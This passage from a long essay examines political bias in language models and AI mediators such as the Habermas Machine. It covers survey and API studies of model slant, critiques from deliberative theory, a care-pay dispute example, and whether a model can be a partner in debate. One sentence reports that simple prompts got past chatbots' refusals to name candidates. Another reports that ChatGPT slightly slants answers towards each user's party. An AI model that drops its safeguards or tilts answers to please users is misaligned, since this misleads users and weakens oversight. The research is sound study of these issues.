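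Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took 200 questions, some neutral and some angry, from Reddit posts and had five models answer them in their usual way. They also instructed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to write an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging the trade-offs. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated one answer without knowing its source. The scores below run from 0 (everyone strongly disapproves) to 1 (everyone strongly approves), so 0.68 does not mean that 68 per cent of participants approved.

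| Answer | Liberal side | Conservative side | Issues on which it fitted the rule best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.72 | 0.60 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.69 | 0.62 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.70 | 0.64 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0% |
| GPT, for the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0% |
| GPT, for the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0% |

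The two sides gave the balanced answer almost the same score, and each rated it only 0.06 below an answer that argued for its own view. Grok's usual answers were just as even, but both sides liked them less, so the rule needs its first step. Balance was less popular on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion when the answer also included the other side, and one participant wrote about school vouchers that "there are not two sides".

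### Sides, fringes and facts

Applying the rule requires deciding what the sides are. Stray and colleagues sorted people by their answers to one survey question per issue. They did not assume that every dispute divides liberals from conservatives, and their data support this choice, since opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with that division. But the choice of question still matters. Residents divide differently over whether people should have to sell their homes than over whether taxes should rise, so an answer that pleases both groups equally under the first question may please one group more than the other under the second.

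Stray and colleagues suggest identifying the sides of a debate from the distribution of opinion, using the same standard of proportionality that generative social choice applies to a slate of statements. An answer would then include a position if enough people hold it, regardless of how good the arguments for it are. In 1800, the demand for votes for women would have failed this test. The rule therefore suits a model meant to report a debate better than one meant to widen it.

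A side can also be wrong about a fact. Suppose many opponents of selling homes mistakenly believe that the council keeps the whole sale price. An answer that corrects them might be approved by 85 per cent of the other side and 30 per cent of theirs, while one that calls the matter disputed might be approved by 60 per cent and 55 per cent respectively. Under the rule, the misleading answer would then be selected.

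Stray and colleagues expect this to happen less often than critics fear, because people object to their opponents' misleading arguments, which lowers approval of any answer that contains them. In the example, that objection has already lowered approval from 85 to 60 per cent, which isn't enough to prevent the problem. They present the idea as a hypothesis, and their trial could not test it because they chose disputes about values. A better design would apply the rule only to accurate answers. Stray (2025) comes close to this in *Politically Neutral AI*, which lists truthfulness as a goal alongside trust across political divisions. Whoever decides which answers are accurate would still have a good deal of power on contested subjects.

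Another objection is that equal treatment of unequal groups preserves the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small side as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. This is a fair answer when the weaker side is a minority, but some groups, such as tenants or care workers, may be numerous and still have little power.

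A side can also gain by withholding approval from everything except its own view, because the model's answer must then move towards that view to keep approval equal on both sides. This hardly matters in a survey of strangers, but a campaign group that knew how a developer trained its model would have a reason to tell its supporters to complain.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no rule could make a model completely neutral. As the technology journalist Vikhyaat Vivek observes, a model answering a political question must decide which arguments to include, which values to stress and whether giving both sides would help or mislead. It must also choose its words. "Recovering the cost of care from the estate" and "taking the family home" can describe the same policy, and no phrase is exactly neutral between them.

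Refusing to answer is also a choice, and Fisher and colleagues point out that taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even a fact can seem partisan. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and a model replies that the present share is 30 per cent, the user may think the model is endorsing it.

A model that takes moderate positions is not neutral, since those are political positions too, and the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance that not everybody accepts. Nobody could prove that a model was neutral, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and outsiders cannot know a developer's intentions. Models also choose their words partly at random, so even one that was neutral on average would sometimes give a slanted answer.

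Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think developers should try to approximate neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to do it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, offer related information, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased. Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike, reflect each user's outlook, or come with a published account of its leanings. The eighth way is to let people choose between systems with different leanings, which may make the whole market more balanced than any one system.

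Each approach has drawbacks. Setting out every reasonable view takes space and requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Labelling an answer as biased does not stop it from influencing people. Reflecting each user's outlook gives people what they want, but it may entrench their existing views, and it can't help a group whose members have different outlooks and need a single text. Treating everyone alike suits such a group much better.

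Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger reaches a similar position. He thinks perfect neutrality across all cultures and periods is probably impossible in practice, and he also writes of a neutrality that is "good enough".

The argument that political neutrality is impossible is sound, but it rules out only perfect neutrality. A single draft about care has to open with either the homeowners' worries or the tenants', but over a hundred drafts a model can open with each about half the time, and an auditor can check this by counting. The argument does establish that the auditor has to decide what to count, and that people with different politics may reasonably want to count different things.

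### How far current models lean

Most of the models that Stray and colleagues tested leaned liberal by default. The Washington Post found something similar in June 2026 when it put political questions to six leading models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most balanced. According to The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, 80 per cent of ChatGPT's answers leaned left and 3 per cent leaned right. Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of cases. Claude did so in 57 per cent and leaned left in the rest.

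Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is unusual in how mixed its leanings are. The Post found that 40 per cent of its answers leaned left and 33 per cent right. Stray and colleagues likewise found that it favoured liberals on some issues, such as abortion, and conservatives on others, such as deportation. Its two average scores in their trial were almost equal partly because these leanings cancelled out, so nearly equal averages don't show that a model is even-handed on any particular question.

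A model's leaning also depends on its owner. FlowingData (2025) describes a New York Times test of Grok before and after a series of updates by xAI. By July 2025, Grok's answers to more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy, had moved to the right. Its answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so xAI could evidently shift its answers, though not all in the direction he wanted.

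Developers also publish their own tests. In November 2025 Anthropic compared six models, including its own Claude and several competitors, and released the data so that others could check the results, according to Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic*. The company has trained Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a political view in a way that people who hold it would recognise as theirs. OpenAI and Meta have published evaluations too. Stray and colleagues criticise all three companies for considering only the American division between liberals and conservatives, not asking people to judge the answers, and not rigorously defining terms such as "balance" and "bias". They also call the methods opaque, which seems harsh on Anthropic if it released its data. Outsiders still need to repeat such tests, because the same company writes the test, trains the model and reports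 the score.

In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. In *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray complained that the order didn't define the term, which leaves suppliers unsure what to build and lets officials decide afterwards what counts as neutral. In May 2026 he and his colleagues reported that companies had responded by using various tests of neutrality to tune their models. A month later, The Decoder concluded from the Post's results that the political pressure had not yet changed the models' leftward lean.

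Brookings, a Washington think tank, accepts that chatbots have skewed liberal but warns that pressure to make them more conservative to please the administration would undermine trust in them. The worry is reasonable whichever party is in office. A government is a party to most political disputes, so it is poorly placed to judge whether a model treats the government's critics fairly. A published test that anyone could run would reduce this problem, and Stray offered his own for this purpose.

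### Forced choices and ordinary chats

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governorships in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Convovo instructed them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT chose Democrats in 97 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races.

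Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy reported on the CITP Blog that ChatGPT almost never told users whom to vote for. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races to question it through their own accounts in the last days before the vote. Some of the questions asked whom to vote for, given a concern such as the cost of living. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers.

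Part of the explanation is that Convovo used a forced choice, which records the direction of a leaning but not its strength. A model that prefers one party in every race will choose it nearly every time, whether the preference is slight or strong. The figure of 97 per cent therefore shows that GPT's leaning is consistent, but doesn't show how much of it would appear in an answer that could set out both candidates' positions.

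The two studies also accessed the models differently. Convovo used an API, which lets software send requests to a model without going through the ordinary app. The app adds the company's instructions, tools and sometimes a memory of the user's earlier conversations. When Convovo put the same question to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both declined to choose. OpenAI cited this in its defence. Even an API does not always give researchers access to the model alone. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

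Testing a model through its API instead of its app does not always make much difference. NPR reports that when Anthropic objected that API tests might miss some of Claude's safeguards, Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared the API with the website and found similar answers. But that study looked at accuracy. API tests are more likely to miss a refusal to name a candidate, because a company can add that behavior to its app.

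A model's neutrality can also disappear in the app itself. Parikh said that simple prompts got past the refusals and produced much the same choices as before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to stop a Republican candidate for mayor. She asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. This was a recommendation, but it is weak evidence of Claude's own leaning because she had supplied the aim herself.

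About a week after the election, the Princeton researchers repeated their test with 167 users, with the questions in the past tense. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, most often a Democrat. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the change of tense caused this. Either way, ChatGPT's earlier restraint seems to have been a precaution for an upcoming vote.

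Convovo's most useful result may come from a small test in which Parikh repeated the exercise for 30 races with internet search turned off. GPT still chose Democrats in 24 races, chose a Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok declined to choose in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was already in the model, while Grok's came from what it searched for and which sites it found. With search on, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of Grok's answers. Thirty races are too few for precise figures, but the difference between the two models is large.

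### Different answers for different people

The Princeton researchers mainly wanted to know whether ChatGPT slants its answers towards the person asking. Each participant asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. A model rarely gives the same answer twice, so without this repetition ordinary variation could look like personalisation. Two other models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used the memory.

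Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers in the same setting did, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. They were at least a point closer to that party 19 per cent of the time and at least a point further away 14 per cent of the time. Answers to Democrats named the Republican candidate first 48 per cent of the time with memory on, down from 56 per cent without it.

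These effects are small, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. After the election, the pull towards the user's party was slightly weaker and no longer statistically clear. The slant common to all users' answers was larger. On news questions asked both before and after the vote, answers averaged 0.93 points towards the Democratic side before it and 0.92 after, roughly nine times the average effect of personalisation. Some of this slant may be accurate reporting of news that happened to favour Democrats, which a slant rating cannot distinguish from bias.

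Even a small slant tailored to the user is awkward for public deliberation, because nobody can detect it from a single account. Two neighbours might ask the same question before a meeting, receive answers with slightly different emphases, and each assume the other had read the same thing. An MIT researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) suggests that chatbots should start with a fairly generic answer and let the user draw out the rest. A public body has a simpler remedy, because it can run a model that has no memory of any user.

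### From answering to drafting

The measurements above apply only indirectly to a mediator such as the Habermas Machine, which does not answer political questions from its own resources.

There are reasons to expect less slant. Grok's Republican choices disappeared when it could not search, and a model that works only from residents' paragraphs does not search. Instructions can also reduce slant. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, GPT's usual answers scored 0.12 higher with liberals than with conservatives, but the gap shrank to 0.01 when they told it to present both sides. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a voter guide that used a language model with non-partisan data from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters, those who used the guide rated it unbiased, though people can't easily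 notice what a guide has left out.

But GPT's choices remained Democratic without search, so restricting a model to supplied material will not remove a preference it acquired in training. The balanced answers also had an easy format, with one paragraph for each side. A group statement has to combine the sides in a single text, so the model must choose which reason to put first, which to soften and which phrase to use for both sides.

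An organiser also cannot predict the direction of any slant from the American results. Stray and colleagues found that many issues fit the liberal–conservative division badly even in the United States, and a model that leans left on gun control might lean either way on who should pay for care in Camden.

An organiser could test the model for bias directly, and with little effort, by giving it three paragraphs against selling homes and two in favour, then three in favour and two against, with the arguments matched as closely as possible for length and quality. If one set of drafts includes the minority's reasons and the other leaves them out, the model is favouring a side. The test would have to cover many drafts and several issues, and it would not detect a bias in the design of the procedure itself, but it would measure the model on the task it will perform.

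## Which idea of democracy does an AI mediator build in?

A mediator that treats the supporters of every party alike may still favour one view of what politics is for. A designer who thinks discussion should produce a text everyone can sign will build a different mediator from one who thinks it should help opponents understand what divides them. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examined the Habermas Machine for such assumptions and found "a very narrow conception of deliberative democracy" in its design. He worked from published papers because only the designers had used the system, so his conclusions are about its design, not how a council or an assembly might use it.

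### What the mediator maximises

The Habermas Machine looks for the statement that a group will rank highest. Palomo Hernández calls its idea of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it adds up how far each option satisfies people's preferences and picks the highest total. That is true of the 2022 predecessor, which could choose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, but less true of the later system, whose counting rule compares majorities and ignores strength of feeling. His wider objection, that deliberation should let people ask what they ought to prefer, applies to any counting rule, because everyone can rank a statement first without it having helped them ask that question.

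Making agreement the target also means that a deliberation that ends without it counts as a failure. Palomo Hernández objects that deliberation can succeed without agreement, because it can improve the arguments and make a later decision more legitimate. A ranking always has a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the options, so the procedure cannot end with the finding that the two sides are irreconcilable. Organisers could partly fix this with little effort by asking people whether they endorse the winning statement, setting a minimum level of endorsement, as the Camden panel did, and reporting when no statement reaches it.

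A mediator could also aim at more than endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes choosing the draft with the highest score on this formula:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects the main clusters of opinion, and diversity measures how well it reflects the minority ones. Erasure measures how much of the participants' important criticism it omits. The Greek letters are weights. Suppose two drafts on who should pay for care have equal coverage and diversity. The first draft scores 0.80 for endorsement and 0.50 for erasure, and the second scores 0.72 and 0.10. The first wins only if endorsement counts more than five times as much as erasure. Whether it should is a political question, so the paper suggests that facilitators and representatives of the participants agree on limits for the weights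 before the discussion starts. The proposed system has not yet been tested.

### Whether participants speak to each other

People who use the Habermas Machine write and vote in private. Palomo Hernández concludes that they never defend their views to one another or test anyone else's, so the procedure isn't deliberation. He compares it to a factory that divides a skilled job into simple tasks. The participants supply the raw material, and the machine relates one person's reasons to another's.

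He also claims that argument between participants cannot explain why their opinions changed, and that the machine imposes an agreement it predicts they will accept. This goes too far, because a draft can carry one resident's reason to another, who can criticise it and prefer a different draft. But the designers' experiments give him some support. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge, while people who received a common draft did. This could be because the draft put the reasons more persuasively, or because it showed people what the rest of the group would accept.

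In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra writes that people who work alone may also miss out on disagreement and emotion. These can be awkward, but they help participants understand the values behind each other's positions. The designers measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand each other. A group might therefore have agreed on a statement without easing the tension between its members.

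Later studies can fill that gap. Li and colleagues, for example, measured empathy and found a small increase that outlasted the discussion. Writing in private also has merit. In one of Camden's discussions two people hardly spoke, whereas the Habermas Machine prompts everyone for a paragraph, and confident speakers cannot interrupt. Sætra wants AI to support the human part of deliberation, not replace it. An assembly could meet that condition by talking first and asking for a draft afterwards.

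### Where opinions come from and who sets the question

An AI mediator can work with the opinions people already hold or help people form better ones. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine in a sample "system card", a form that describes what a system does. According to the card, the machine does not inform participants and only seeks common ground among people who are already informed. Palomo Hernández, working from the designers' papers, argues that the machine treats preferences as formed outside deliberation.

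Opinions did change during the sessions. But to choose its first drafts, the machine uses what participants wrote before hearing from anyone else to predict how they will vote. If a resident wrongly believes that the council keeps the whole price of a house it helps to sell, the machine will look for a draft that suits someone with that belief. An organiser can reduce the problem by running the machine only after participants have questioned experts and one another.

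The choice of questions matters as well. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written. One example was whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, and Palomo Hernández points out that "further" may suggest that these taxes have already risen a lot. The researchers then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, but did not publish a definition of "offensive". Palomo Hernández contrasts this way of choosing questions with the view of Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda. He adds that a model asked for divisive questions will extrapolate from past divisions, and so will miss arrangements that seem settled only because nobody has challenged them yet.

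As he acknowledges, generating questions is not strictly part of the machine, and a group could bring its own. Researchers also have good reason to screen the questions they put to paid volunteers. The objection is stronger when a public body does the screening, though councils set narrow questions without AI too. A mediator may make such a question harder to challenge. Suppose Camden asks whether people should have to sell their homes to pay for care, and one resident thinks the real issue is how much profit care companies make. In a meeting she could say so and the others might take up her point, but if she writes it in a private paragraph to the mediator, she can hope at most for a clause in an answer to the council's question.

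### Agreement in Habermas's theory

The designers named their system after Habermas because, they write, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández thinks they misread Habermas. On his reading, Habermas treats openness to agreement as something people presuppose when they argue. If a homeowner gives a tenant a reason instead of a threat, she is assuming he could come to accept it. That doesn't mean he will, or that the discussion has failed if he doesn't. Palomo Hernández notes that in a 2022 article Habermas even calls consensus "unattainable".

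*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* credits the philosopher Alessandro Volpe with the same reading, that consensus is a precondition of discourse and not its goal. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about software that generates consensus. He questions the nature of the agreement, whether it is morally inclusive, and the kind of rationality it implies. To illustrate the first doubt, two people who add up a bill and get the same total agree in a different way from two people who settle on that figure because neither minds it.

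The designers' appeal to agreement has a basis in Habermas, who treats possible agreement as the test of whether a norm is valid. But a group can't pass that test by choosing vaguer words, so the critics are right that high endorsement is not enough to show that a statement is valid in his sense.

Palomo Hernández adds two requirements that he thinks the machine fails. Fallibility means that people must be able to reopen any outcome, and reflexivity means that they must be able to challenge anything, including the procedure itself. The complaint about fallibility is weak, because nothing in the software stops a group from meeting again, and the designers say that a plurality of views may persist. The complaint about reflexivity is stronger, because participants can turn down a draft but can't change the counting rule or decide to talk instead. A group with a human facilitator can at least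 ask her to do things differently.

### Politics as a contest between groups

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, disagrees with both Habermas and the people who use his name. Mouffe (2000) argues in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* that no procedure is purely neutral, because people can follow one only if they already share certain habits and judgements. She thinks every consensus excludes someone and lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. She proposes "agonistic pluralism", which aims to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. They can compromise, but she regards compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation".

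Mouffe also predicts that if politics offers no clear choice between opposing positions, people will lose interest in it or attach their passions to identities that are harder to bargain over. If she is right, even a fair and efficient search for common ground could do harm. Her claim that a fully inclusive rational consensus is impossible is too sweeping to establish from examples, and some disagreements do end when people hear a good argument. But a mediator built to find agreement will treat every dispute as if it could end that way.

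Other critics of deliberation by lottery emphasise organisation. The American philosopher John Dewey held that a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act together. On this view, people mostly form their political opinions in unions, parties, churches and campaigns. They also learn to bargain there, and they accept a defeat because they expect another chance. Members of a panel chosen by lot can't expect one, because the panel breaks up after it reports. David Robinson has described how American doctors, patients and the families of organ donors spent about ten years arguing over an algorithm for allocating kidneys. They never reconciled all their ideals, but the long argument made them a community able to reach a result that most of them could accept. An AI mediator that finishes in fifteen minutes leaves no time for such a community to form.

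*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related argument by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that "technosolutionism", or treating democracy's troubles as technical problems, leads to depoliticisation and disintermediation. Depoliticisation means presenting a conflict over who gets what as a problem of method, such as finding the right wording. Disintermediation means bypassing the organisations that stand between citizens and the state. For example, a council that has collected a thousand individual answers may see less need to meet the care workers' union.

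Palomo Hernández says that much of this applies to any citizens' assembly, though he thinks AI makes the problems worse. A human facilitator whom a council pays to deliver recommendations by Sunday afternoon will also steer the group towards agreement. But she can change her approach if she sees that the group is stuck, while a developer's choice of target applies in every group that uses the system.

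Organised groups also leave people out. Most participants in Camden's opening phase had never been involved in a council decision before. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) quotes Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's designers, as saying that meaningful deliberation is becoming "increasingly difficult". For people who belong to no organisation, the alternative to an imperfect mediator may be no discussion at all. Councils can use both a mediator and organised groups. In Camden, voluntary organisations noticed that the council's summary contained little about prevention. A union could also use a mediator to help its members settle their demands before it meets the employer.

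### A dispute over pay

Suppose a company that provides home care employs 400 people at £13 an hour, and each of them works 1,500 hours a year. Their union asks for £15 and the company offers £13.40. The company's offer would cost it £240,000 a year and the union's claim £1.2 million, so £960,000 a year separates them. An AI mediator collects opinions from care workers, managers and the families of people who receive care, and produces this draft:

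"Care workers do skilled work and deserve fair pay. Any increase must be affordable, so that people keep the care they rely on."

Almost everyone could endorse this statement, but it is compatible with a rate of either £13.40 or £15. It also leaves open who decides what is affordable. In practice the company will decide, because it keeps the accounts and pays the wages, and the rate stays at £13 until it acts. The company has conceded nothing, even though no phrase in the statement favours it.

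A more specific draft can hide a concession too. Suppose the next one recommends "a phased rise to £14" in two yearly steps of 50p. In the first year the workers would get 50p of the £2 they asked for, only 10p more than the company had already offered. The draft still sounds like an even split, because £14 is halfway between the present rate and the union's claim. A union negotiator would work out the first-year figures at once, but a care worker who reads the draft alone and has to rank it against three others may not.

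The procedure also weakens the union more than the company. The union's power comes from its members' ability to stop work together, but only the opinions that people write privately count in this procedure. The company can still set pay or close the service, whatever anyone writes. Deliberative democrats can reply that bargaining power is a poor guide to fairness. A strike would hurt people who need help to wash and eat, and relatives who give unpaid care have no wages to bargain over.

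Habermas might not have sent this dispute to an AI mediator, since Mouffe reports that he came to accept compromise as the only way to resolve conflicts between interest groups over the distribution of resources. A mediator can still be useful here if its users know what they are asking it for. It may help them discuss what pay would be fair, while the union and the company bargain over the actual rate. Partial agreement can also help. If everyone accepts that the company should pay for travel between visits, the two sides can settle that and argue about the hourly rate.

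### Trust in a neutral author

Readers are more likely to miss a hidden concession if they trust whoever wrote the text. A union member would check a manager's draft for one. In Communications of the ACM, Sætra worries that people who believe a machine is neutral may examine its statements less critically and treat it as an objective arbiter. He thinks researchers should investigate whether people would judge the same words differently if a human mediator had written them.

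Evidence is mixed on whether people give AI mediators false authority. Outsiders who rated the statements in the British experiments thought the machine's were less likely to express the writer's personal opinion, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's German respondents expected a deliberation to be worse if AI ran it. So false authority may be less of a problem among the general public than among people who have agreed to use such a system. Researchers could measure it by giving two groups the same flawed draft, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did, and counting how many in each spot the flaw.

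Palomo Hernández also suspects that research on a peacemaking machine works as marketing for Google, its developer, because it makes AI look less risky and so weakens the demand for regulation. He offers no direct evidence of this motive, and the machine could be useful even if he is right. But a public body would be sensible to let someone other than the supplier decide what the mediator should aim for.

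### Putting the disagreement on the page

A mediator can include the conflict in its draft. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* would require every draft to include a line stating the remaining tensions, and would let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Each person could make three challenges per round, and people from under-represented groups could make more. In the pay dispute, the draft might end: "We do not agree on the hourly rate. The workers want £15 this year, and the company says it can pay £13.40."

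Polis, the platform that groups people by their votes on one another's statements, makes this kind of map its main product. Participants agree, disagree or pass, and do not reply to each other. Suppose it found two groups in the pay dispute, one made up mostly of care workers and the other mostly of families, with these (invented) levels of agreement:

| Statement | Mostly workers | Mostly families |
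|---|---|---|
| The company should pay staff for travel between visits | 94% | 83% |
| Pay should rise to £15 this year | 91% | 34% |
| Staff should not strike while people depend on them | 22% | 79% |
| The council should pay the company more | 88% | 86% |

A mediator looking for common ground would build its statement from the first and last rows. The map also shows the middle two, so a councillor can see that the workers and the families disagree about the strike as well as the money. In the last row, both groups agree that the council should pay, but she may notice that the taxpayers who would bear the cost did not take part, and agreement is often easiest to reach at the expense of people who are absent.

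Polis also has a built-in view of politics. Its groups are patterns in the votes of individuals, and they have no leaders, no funds and no way to bargain. People vote alone at a screen, so Polis, like the Habermas Machine, doesn't provide the argument that Palomo Hernández finds missing. Polis picks out the statements that every group supports, and an organiser who wants good news can publish only those. Even the whole map shows only where people stand, not how much power they have. The union and the company would still have to negotiate the rate, and councillors would have to decide whether to provide the money and then defend their decision to the people who pay.

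## Can a language model be a partner in democratic deliberation?

Unlike a mediator, a partner in deliberation argues for its own view and is entitled to a reply. Suppose that Camden gives a language model a seat on its care panel, and the model argues as well as any resident about whether people should have to sell their homes to pay for care. It describes the rules on care charges accurately, responds to objections, and changes its position when a tenant makes a good point.

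To be a partner in deliberation, a language model would have to do more than argue well. It would have to mean what it says, stand by it, and be accountable to others for it. It would also have to live under the decision it helps to make and meet the other participants as an equal. People sometimes fall short of these conditions too, but a resident who lies to the panel could have told the truth. With a language model, the doubt is whether it can meet the conditions at all.

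### Meaning what one says

Suppose a care worker tells the panel: "I look after a man who skips lunch because my visits are too short, and it frightens me. The council ought to pay for longer ones." On Habermas's account, she is making three kinds of "validity claim". She claims that it is true that the man skips lunch, that it would be right for the council to pay, and that she is sincere about her fear. A listener can dispute any of these, and the care worker then has to defend it. She can defend the first by describing what she has seen and the second by appealing to norms she and her listeners share. She can defend the third only by acting, over time, like someone who is frightened for him.

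A language model could produce the same sentences as a human participant, but Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that it would not be making the same claims. Each kind of claim depends on a different relation the speaker has, whether to the natural world, to a society of peers, or to her own inner life. He thinks a chatbot has none of these relations, because its factual statements derive from texts by people who observed things, it is nobody's neighbour or colleague, and it has no feelings, such as fear, to be sincere about. He calls such systems "linguistic machines" because they perform impressively in conversation but are not agents who seek an understanding with anyone.

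Monti adds that people who deliberate can question both their opinions and the rules they argue by. If a developer bans certain words, a chatbot cannot use them, contest the ban or revise it. It corrects mistakes that users point out, but he regards this as adapting to input, not as reflecting on its own position.

Parts of this argument are less convincing than others. A model that can search the web can look up this year's care budget, so it is in no worse a position than a panellist who repeats a figure from an expert's talk. It can also write a criticism of its own instructions, although it can't change them. And Monti mostly assumes, rather than argues, that models have no inner states. But the care worker will be in the man's kitchen tomorrow and can tell the panel what she finds there. The model visits nobody, so any first-person account it gave of such a visit would be made up.

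Monti thinks better explanations would narrow the gap. A model might show which of its training sources bear most on a statement, instead of generating a justification that merely sounds right. That would treat the resident as someone with a right to an explanation. It would tell her where the statement came from, but she would still have nobody who believes it and will defend it.

### What a good argument earns

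An obvious reply is that whether a reason is good doesn't depend on who gives it. Suppose the model points out that, even with a lifetime cap of £90,000, care costs could use up the whole value of a house worth £80,000. The residents can check this themselves, and they would be foolish to ignore it because it came from a model.

Monti (2024) accepts much of this in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, granting that models can explain difficult ideas, introduce neglected ones, and help people whom a disability or a lack of education puts at a disadvantage in debate. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless and that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat them as speech. Mallory still thinks chatbots can give people knowledge, and connects this with the way people learn from scientific instruments.

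The reply therefore shows that a model can contribute to a deliberation, but not that the model is owed an answer. The panel wrongs the care worker if it ignores her. If it ignores the model's point about the cap, it reasons badly and may wrong the owner of the £80,000 house, but it does not wrong the model unless the model has interests of its own. Once a resident says she agrees with the point, the others owe her an answer.

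The reply also works only for reasons that listeners can check. When a man says that his mother stopped eating after she moved into a care home, the panel has to decide whether to trust him. When a woman says she would accept a higher council tax if the money went on care, her statement matters because she would have to pay the tax. If a model made these statements, the first would be fiction and the second would not commit anyone to anything.

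### Who answers for what a model says

Some philosophers doubt that a model can even make an assertion, because asserting something exposes the speaker to the consequences of being wrong. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion in *AI assertion*: the speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may let a model meet the first, but it will still fail the second.

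A panellist who invents figures loses the others' trust, and that loss matters to her. The panel could protect itself from a model that invents figures by no longer using it, but it is hard to call this a sanction if the model has nothing to lose. Apologies raise a similar difficulty. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) gives reasons to think that chatbots are not the kind of linguistic or moral agents who can apologise, and calls their apologies "bullshit".

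When a chatbot makes a false statement, the person it misleads can be left with nobody to turn to. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines a digital assistant that tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, which is true only in Hong Kong. A false assertion creates an obligation to the particular people who heard it, so someone owes this user an apology or an excuse, yet nobody seems to be the right person to give it. Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as its owner's proxy does not solve the problem, and that responsibility seems to fit the chatbot itself best. He concludes that we must either deny that such machines really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option. That might describe people's conversations with chatbots more accurately, but a resident misled by a model would still need a person who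 can put things right.

Other philosophers look for a person on whose behalf the chatbot speaks. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses an example from Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and she conveys his request as his proxy. The paper objects that a proxy normally has a clear principal, the person it speaks for, and that advanced chatbots seem to do more than pass on somebody else's words.

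Suppose the model wrongly tells Camden's panel that home sales pay for a third of the borough's care. One option is to hold the developer responsible. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* argues that AI companies are morally responsible when using a chatbot leads to harm, because they keep some control over it after its release and can monitor how people use it. This is a good reason to blame a developer whose model often invents figures. But the developer has probably never thought about care in Camden, and could not defend a view about it.

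The operator, here the council or whoever runs the panel for it, chose the model, wrote the prompt and supplied the documents, so it can correct the figure for everyone who heard it. The operator should not also have to defend the model's opinions, because that would in effect give the council a member on the panel meant to advise it.

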